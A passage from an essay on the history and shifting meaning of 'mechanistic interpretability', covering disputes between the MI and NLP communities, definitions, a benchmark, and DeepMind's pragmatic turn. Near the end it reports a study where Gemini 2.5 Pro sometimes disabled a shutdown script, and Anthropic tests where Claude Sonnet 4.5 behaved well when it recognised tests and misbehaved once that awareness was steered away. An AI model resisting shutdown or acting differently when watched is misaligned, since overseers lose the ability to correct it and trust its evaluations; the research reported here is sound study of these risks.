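where $u$ and $v$ are lists of numbers chosen to alter that fact and as little else as possible. Only this editing method appears on the non-MI list. A guide to explaining networks can reasonably separate a way of finding a fact from a way of overwriting it, so the case is weaker evidence of a cultural boundary than Saphra and Wiegreffe suggest.

Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the first use of patching on neural networks to two papers from 2020, one by Jesse Vig and colleagues and one that Geiger and colleagues published at BlackboxNLP. Belinkov, a founder of that workshop, co-authored both the Vig paper and the ROME paper. NLP interpretability researchers had therefore been using patching for two years by 2022, the date the guide gives for its origin.

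The guide also lists probing as non-MI. This follows from its technical definition, since a probe doesn't recover an algorithm from weights. Nanda later told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", though probing still didn't meet that definition.

### The complaints about reinvention

In 2023 MI researchers began to publish at academic conferences, where NLP researchers could see what they cited. Saphra and Wiegreffe collect reactions from Twitter. Andreas was "excited" that it was once again the time of year "when we reinvent probing". Shauli Ravfogel wrote that many of one post's claims, apart from those about the autoencoder, had appeared before, and that its failure to acknowledge earlier work was "not atypical". Belinkov welcomed a paper on controlling language models through their representations but regretted that it ignored about five years of research. He appears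 to have meant the paper that introduced representation engineering, which Kästner and Crook count as MI.

Michael Saxon complained that many people who studied language models didn't engage with the ACL literature, but he also faulted policies that made it harder for junior researchers to post and publicise preprints. Saphra and Wiegreffe agree that the ACL's preprint policy discouraged submissions, and note that the ACL has since changed it.

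Belinkov publicly invited MI researchers to submit to NLP venues, and BlackboxNLP invited some of them to a panel on mechanistic interpretability in Singapore in December 2023. The proceedings of BlackboxNLP (2023) mention the panel and record 66 submissions. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, Nanda conceded on the panel that the MI community had begun trying to publish at general machine learning conferences, but not at the specialised NLP venues.

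Similar criticism came from within AI safety. Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, argued in 2023 that safety researchers working on interpretability formed a small circle with close personal ties, and that they often advised junior researchers to start projects without reading much first. His main example was research on neurons that respond to several unrelated things, which Olah's team called "polysemantic" and explained by "superposition", the idea that a network stores more features than it has neurons. Casper pointed out that deep learning researchers had studied much the same problem since 2012 under the name "entanglement", and that a 2016 paper on word vectors had already used both "polysemous" and "superposition". He accepted that Olah's team probably knew the entanglement literature and that its later papers discussed earlier work more fully, but he thought the new vocabulary had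 divided researchers working on the same problem into two groups.

One reader replied in agreement and added that causal scrubbing, a method from Redwood Research for testing explanations of a network, closely resembled the work on causal abstraction by Geiger and his colleagues. Others defended reinvention, arguing that a fresh start can move a field forward. The most careful objection was that two groups often write about the same topic but seldom do the same technical work, so a critic should have to show that a specific result claimed as new had already appeared elsewhere. Casper answered that he was more concerned about confusion and redundant work than about missing citations. The demand for a specific earlier result also applies to Saphra and Wiegreffe's precedents. Their patching example meets it, since they name the earlier papers that used the technique, but their comparison between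 neuron studies and circuits doesn't.

### A different ancestry

Casper's precedents came mostly from general deep learning. In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, Lee Sharkey (2025), the first author of the 2025 review, argues that MI inherited almost all its concepts, methods and standards from computational neuroscience and connectionism, the older research tradition that modelled the mind with simple neural networks. Neuroscientists already said that networks "represent" things, and that many neurons can share one representation. In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel worked out what single neurons do by finding the stimuli that excite them most, and MI researchers do the same when they search a dataset for the inputs that most activate a unit. Neuroscientists cool or burn parts of a brain to see what stops working, and MI researchers set activations to zero for the same reason. In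 2005 neuroscientists reported a neuron that responded to Jennifer Aniston, and in 2021 researchers at OpenAI found one in an artificial network that responded to Donald Trump.

Sharkey begins the history of MI around 2012, with studies of image classifiers, and mentions almost none of the NLP work that Saphra and Wiegreffe describe. But he too finds that the field was slow to learn from its predecessors. Neuroscientists had known about neurons with mixed responses since perhaps 1998, yet the MI community treated them as a crisis. Neuroscientists had also used sparse coding, the idea behind sparse autoencoders, since 1996, but the MI community adopted it only around 2022.

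Sharkey calls this view subjective and says it reflects his own path into the field. Adam Shai, commenting on the essay, disputed one of its examples, a 2013 study of recurrent networks that Sharkey thought MI researchers had overlooked. Shai said the study's method applied only to recurrent networks and probably couldn't have been used on the image classifiers of the time. Sharkey accepted the point and called the boundary of MI "fairly arbitrary". He also doubted that knowing the neuroscience would have saved the community a lot of time.

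The two histories are compatible because Sharkey traces ideas, while Saphra and Wiegreffe trace people. But Sharkey's history weakens any suggestion that MI took its methods from NLP. Sparse coding and disabling components are both older than NLP interpretability, so the two communities could have taken them separately from a common source.

### How good is the evidence?

The precedents are dated publications and easy to verify, but it is much harder to show that MI researchers as a group ignored them. Saphra and Wiegreffe, who have a stake in the matter because they wrote several of the neglected papers, quote complaints from six people on social media. Nanda's concession is better evidence because it came from the other side, but it was about where MI researchers publish, not what they read. Saphra and Wiegreffe also observe that popular MI guides often begin their literature reviews in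 2021 or 2022. Nanda's 2022 guide is a partial exception because it links to a review of probing and a survey of BERT research.

Citation counts would help test the complaints about what the MI community read, but Saphra and Wiegreffe give none. Mosbach and colleagues built a citation graph of 185,384 papers, starting from everything that the ACL and EMNLP conferences published from 2018 to 2023. They found that most citations of interpretability papers came from outside interpretability. But they sorted papers by conference track, such as machine translation or ethics, not by community. Their starting set also leaves out BlackboxNLP, the machine learning conferences, and the forum and blog posts where most early MI work appeared. They also surveyed 138 people in NLP, some of whom named MI papers and blog posts as influences on their work. That is some evidence that NLP researchers were reading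 the MI community by 2024, but it doesn't show what the MI community read. Testing the complaints would require sorting papers by the membership rule and counting how often each group cites relevant earlier work by the other.

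## The broad cultural sense: how the label spread and how it is used now

In the broad cultural sense, any interpretability research counts as mechanistic, whoever did it and whether or not it looks inside a model. Saphra and Wiegreffe think the term came to mean this because people outside the MI community had good reasons to adopt it. After the quarrels of 2023, many NLP researchers began to call their work mechanistic to show that they were part of the same conversation. Olah, who coined the term, wrote in 2024 that it had become "an umbrella term for a variety of other things".

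### Why NLP researchers adopted it

Saphra and Wiegreffe give practical reasons for using the label. In 2024 Sasha Rush, a professor at Cornell Tech, asked incoming PhD students which area excited them most, and they overwhelmingly answered "mechanistic interpretability". A professor who wants to recruit those students has a reason to use the phrase. So does anyone who needs a grant, because charities associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, had given millions of dollars to MI research. Student societies at some elite universities also offered free meals at discussions of MI and existential risk.

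All this makes the label attractive, but it doesn't show that NLP researchers adopted it because of incentives. Saphra and Wiegreffe name no laboratory that changed how it described its work to attract students or money. Another possible explanation is that much NLP work on probes and neurons already met the broad technical sense, so researchers could accurately call it mechanistic. Better evidence for the role of incentives would be NLP researchers applying the label to studies of inputs and outputs alone, which neither technical sense covers, but Saphra and Wiegreffe cite no such case.

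Saphra and Wiegreffe say the two communities did not merge, despite sharing a name. NLP interpretability researchers still draw more on linguistics and on automata theory, which studies what simple abstract machines can compute. An automata theorist might ask whether a network can recognise correctly nested brackets, which requires keeping count of how many are open. MI researchers still build heavily on circuits and often take their next topic from Anthropic's results. Saphra and Wiegreffe list eleven follow-ups from 2024 alone to Anthropic's 2023 work on sparse autoencoders. They also cite seven papers on sparse representations, published between 2018 and 2023, as evidence of an older interest in NLP. Most of these differences are matters of degree. Both groups study how models change during training, for instance, and interest in linguistics was growing within MI.

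The groups also kept to different venues, and MI researchers founded their own workshops. But NLP researchers spoke at MI events, and Saphra was a panellist at the ICML Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2024). In their introduction to that workshop, the organisers acknowledged "relatively separate threads of work in industry and academia", each with slightly different notation and terminology.

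### One word for two groups

Interpretability researchers argued about terminology long before they began using "mechanistic". Cynthia Rudin proposed in 2019 that only models designed to be understood are "interpretable", and that researchers can at best "explain" a large black-box network. Saphra and Wiegreffe remark that anyone who calls research on such networks "interpretability" has already dismissed this distinction. Other disputes led to better terms. For example, after arguing over whether attention is explanation, researchers had separate words for explanations that are faithful to the model and those that people merely find plausible.

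In their appendix, Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that NLP researchers adopted "mechanistic", a mark of group membership, without the debate in shared venues that usually settles disputes over words like "feature". A careful reader can discover from two papers that they use "feature" differently, but when two groups both say they do mechanistic interpretability, a reader may assume that the groups know each other's work. Saphra and Wiegreffe fear that the common label therefore hides a deep division, which leads researchers to duplicate work and learn less from one another.

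The duplication Saphra and Wiegreffe document began before the groups shared a label, so the label can't have caused it. At most, the label makes later duplication harder to notice. It could also help, because a student who searches for "mechanistic interpretability" is now more likely to find work from both groups.

### What people mean by it in 2025 and 2026

The MI community's own workshops show how quickly the term widened. In 2024 the organisers at ICML defined MI as reverse engineering, asked whether it could beat "strong non-mechanistic baselines such as representation engineering", and also suggested linear probing as a baseline. A year later, the call for the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) at NeurIPS, another leading machine learning conference, invited work that helps researchers "use the internal states of neural networks to understand them", a description that covers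 linear probing. The organisers added in August that they took "an expansive view" of what would advance the field. For the next workshop, at ICML in July 2026, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno, in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, described MI simply as "the study of how neural networks function", which, read literally, includes research that doesn't look inside the network.

*What did “scheming” and “mech interp” mean pre-2023?*, a 2026 LessWrong post, explains the change to newcomers reading "ancient texts" (anything from before 2024). According to the post, "mech interp" now covers any technique that examines weights or activations to understand, explain or predict a model's behaviour. People once called these "transparency techniques". Reverse engineering a network, which people used to call "mech interp", is now "ambitious mech interp". Readers can therefore misunderstand old predictions.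 An author who wrote in 2022 that mech interp would let us detect a deceptive model may have meant that researchers would reconstruct the model's algorithms, but a reader today might think of a probe.

One commenter found it "perverse" to apply the term to linear probes that have nothing to do with mechanisms, and suggested other names:

- "mechanistic interpretability" for the study of mechanisms by which a network computes something useful, such as Olah's curve detectors;
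- "interpretability" or "transparency" for examining weights and activations to find out anything useful or interesting;
- "ambitious mechanistic interpretability" for understanding every step from raw input to final output.

The first of these is close to the narrow technical sense, and the last is the end-to-end requirement that Geiger and Mueller favour. The commenter admitted they were not a practitioner. Someone replied that people do use the term that broadly, and linked to the posters from the ICML 2026 workshop. Another commenter wished that everyone entering the field would read "Mechanistic?" to understand its origins.

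Most of these definitions express the broad technical sense, not the broad cultural one, because they still require researchers to examine a model's internals. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, make the boundary explicit. They use "mechanistic" for work with a model's internals and "interpretability" for work that aims to understand or explain its behaviour, which gives four combinations:

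| | Aims to understand the model | Has another aim |
|---|---|---|
| Uses internals | Mechanistic interpretability | Steering a model to control what it does |
| Does not use internals | Reading the reasoning a model writes out | Most ordinary machine learning |

In the broad cultural sense, everything in the left-hand column would be MI. Nanda, Engels and colleagues classify the lower half of that column as non-mechanistic. Yet they defend the breadth of their technical definition partly on the grounds that it fits what the MI community already does. They observe that many MI researchers work on things other than mechanisms, and give the example of sparse autoencoders, which they consider too inaccurate to count as reverse engineering.

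The cultural senses are easier to find in conversation. In a 2025 interview, 80,000 Hours asked Nanda how mechanistic interpretability (MI) might help when artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives. One of his examples was his team's study of a model that seemed to be trying to preserve itself. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved maths problems in an environment where it could disable a script that would shut it down, and sometimes it did. The team read the model's written reasoning, suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it, and rewrote the prompt to say that shutdown took absolute precedence. After that, the model always complied. The researchers never looked at an activation, so the study doesn't meet the definition Nanda gave a few minutes later, "using the internals of a model to understand it". It counts as MI only in the cultural senses, either because an MI team did it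 or because the term covers all interpretability.

### Have the communities converged?

Barez and colleagues write in their November 2026 survey that previously scattered communities "increasingly converged under this term". They also apply the term to earlier work, including Geoffrey Hinton's 1986 work on distributed representations and Jeffrey Elman's 1991 analysis of a recurrent network. Besides Saphra, the authors include several researchers with long records in NLP, among them Yanai Elazar, Mor Geva and Hassan Sajjad. The author list is some evidence of convergence, but the survey includes no measurements, and people who agree to write a survey of MI together are not a random sample.

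A year earlier, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka had written that academia had not broadly adopted the term. Their searches of Web of Science, a database of academic publications, give an idea of the scale:

| Search phrase | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "mechanistic interpretability" | 3 | 9 | 23 |
| "explainable artificial intelligence" | 934 | 1,274 | 1,963 |

These figures greatly understate the amount of MI research. The 2024 ICML workshop alone accepted 93 papers, four times as many as the database lists for that whole year, but did not publish them as formal proceedings. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka acknowledge that databases also miss blog posts and papers that don't use the name. But the searches return some papers unrelated to neural networks, because biologists and engineers speak of mechanistic models too. The two surveys may not disagree, because the term could have spread among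 people who study the internals of language models and still be rare in the much larger field of explainable AI. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka ran their searches in spring 2025, so they could not count later papers.

Philosophers have extended the label too, but for a different reason. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) set aside the usage that restricts MI to one community. They include earlier and parallel work in NLP and computer vision, and they "happily extend" the label to older research in explainable AI with similar aims. They are using something like the narrow technical sense rather than the broad cultural one, because they admit work from any community provided that it seeks the causal mechanisms behind a model's behaviour. They even welcome behavioural experiments as evidence about which mechanism is at work, though not as a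 substitute for finding it.

Joint projects are better evidence of convergence than definitions are. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues published *MIB* (2025), the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, at ICML. It tests MI methods, and its 23 authors include Wiegreffe, Belinkov and Iván Arcuschin, a co-organiser of the 2026 MI workshop. BlackboxNLP then built a competition on the benchmark for its November 2025 meeting in Suzhou. The tasks, described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* by Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), include the sentences about John and Mary that Kevin Wang and colleagues used to find their circuit, and multiple-choice questions from Wiegreffe's research.

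Entrants in the main track submit circuits of different sizes, from 0.1 to 50 per cent of the model. The organisers keep the activations inside each circuit, replace all the others with activations from an altered input, and calculate

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the model's preference for the right answer over the answer to the altered input. $N$ is the intact model, $C$ is the model with only the circuit intact, and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything replaced. Suppose the intact model prefers "Mary" to "John" by 3 points, and prefers "John" by 3 once everything has been replaced. If a circuit with 5 per cent of the components still prefers "Mary" by 2.4, then $f = (2.4 + 3)/(3 + 3) = 0.9$. One of the two scores measures how far $f$ strays from 1 across all the sizes. On the John and Mary task in GPT-2 Small, circuits chosen at random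 score 0.75, the best earlier methods 0.03 and the best entries 0.02, where 0 is perfect.

The second track applies the same principle to methods that turn activations into readable concepts, such as sparse autoencoders. Entrants specify where a concept is and how to read it. The organisers then change it and check whether the model's answer changes as predicted. So while the MI workshops moved towards the broad technical sense, the NLP workshop ran a contest that only work in the narrow technical sense could win. Arad and colleagues received only ten methods from four teams, one of which included Yaniv Nikankin, a co-author of the benchmark.

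The organisers of BlackboxNLP, the NLP community's main workshop, use the label more narrowly than the MI community does, at least in their official list of topics. In the call for papers for BlackboxNLP (2026), held in Budapest in October, they list mechanistic interpretability as one of sixteen topics and describe it as reverse engineering. Decoding information from internal representations, steering, formal languages and the linguistic properties of word representations have separate entries. This counts against the claim that the term now covers all interpretability research.

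### The pragmatic turn

Saphra and Wiegreffe end their paper by warning that if the alignment community turned away from MI, many researchers might leave and some "generous resources" might disappear. Some people in that community already doubted that MI would do much to reduce the risks of AI. Saphra and Wiegreffe expected other researchers to continue, out of curiosity and a belief that people should understand the tools they use.

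In December 2025 Nanda and his colleagues announced that the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind had given up on completely reverse engineering neural networks. They were disappointed by the progress of ambitious work, including their own. They now choose problems directly relevant to AGI safety and measure progress on a "proxy task", which stands in for the real goal and can be tested on current models. They recommend trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting, probing and steering.

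Their main example is Anthropic's alignment testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The tests found no misaligned behaviour, because the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic found a steering vector for this awareness and subtracted it from the model's activations, and the model then misbehaved in about 8 per cent of cases. Nanda, Engels and colleagues note that the vector might itself contain concepts related to misalignment and so have caused the misbehaviour, though they doubt it. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method. The DeepMind team, which had spent much of 2024 on autoencoders, had expected probes built from autoencoder features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they generally didn't.

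They say this is no longer mechanistic interpretability ("We would say no, it is not"), but add that they don't much care what people call their team. It would still be MI in the narrow cultural sense, since some of the community's best-known members are doing it. The work also brings their methods closer to those of NLP interpretability, where probing and steering both have precedents. Their purpose remains different, because they judge a project by whether it will help AGI go well, and few linguists would choose projects that way.

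Nanda did not want others to abandon the field. He told 80,000 Hours that he had gone from seeing a low chance that MI would be "an incredibly big deal" to a high chance that it would be "a medium big deal". One commenter on the December post objected to the new approach, arguing that important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity and that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for. Nanda, Engels and colleagues accept that this may be true and report disagreement within their own team, but think curiosity-driven work already attracts more researchers than its value warrants. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, concedes that it is hard to win support for a slow bet on understanding when time seems short, but calls the pragmatic case "quietly broken".

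The alignment community has not abandoned MI so far. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers work on pragmatic interpretability. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno report that more than 600 people attended the NeurIPS workshop in 2025, but it took place in the same month as the DeepMind announcement, so we can't judge the announcement's effect from that attendance. They designed the 2026 programme to encourage debate between the pragmatic and ambitious camps. Barez and colleagues list both approaches among six orientations within mechanistic interpretability, although the best-known advocates of the pragmatic approach say the name doesn't fit it.
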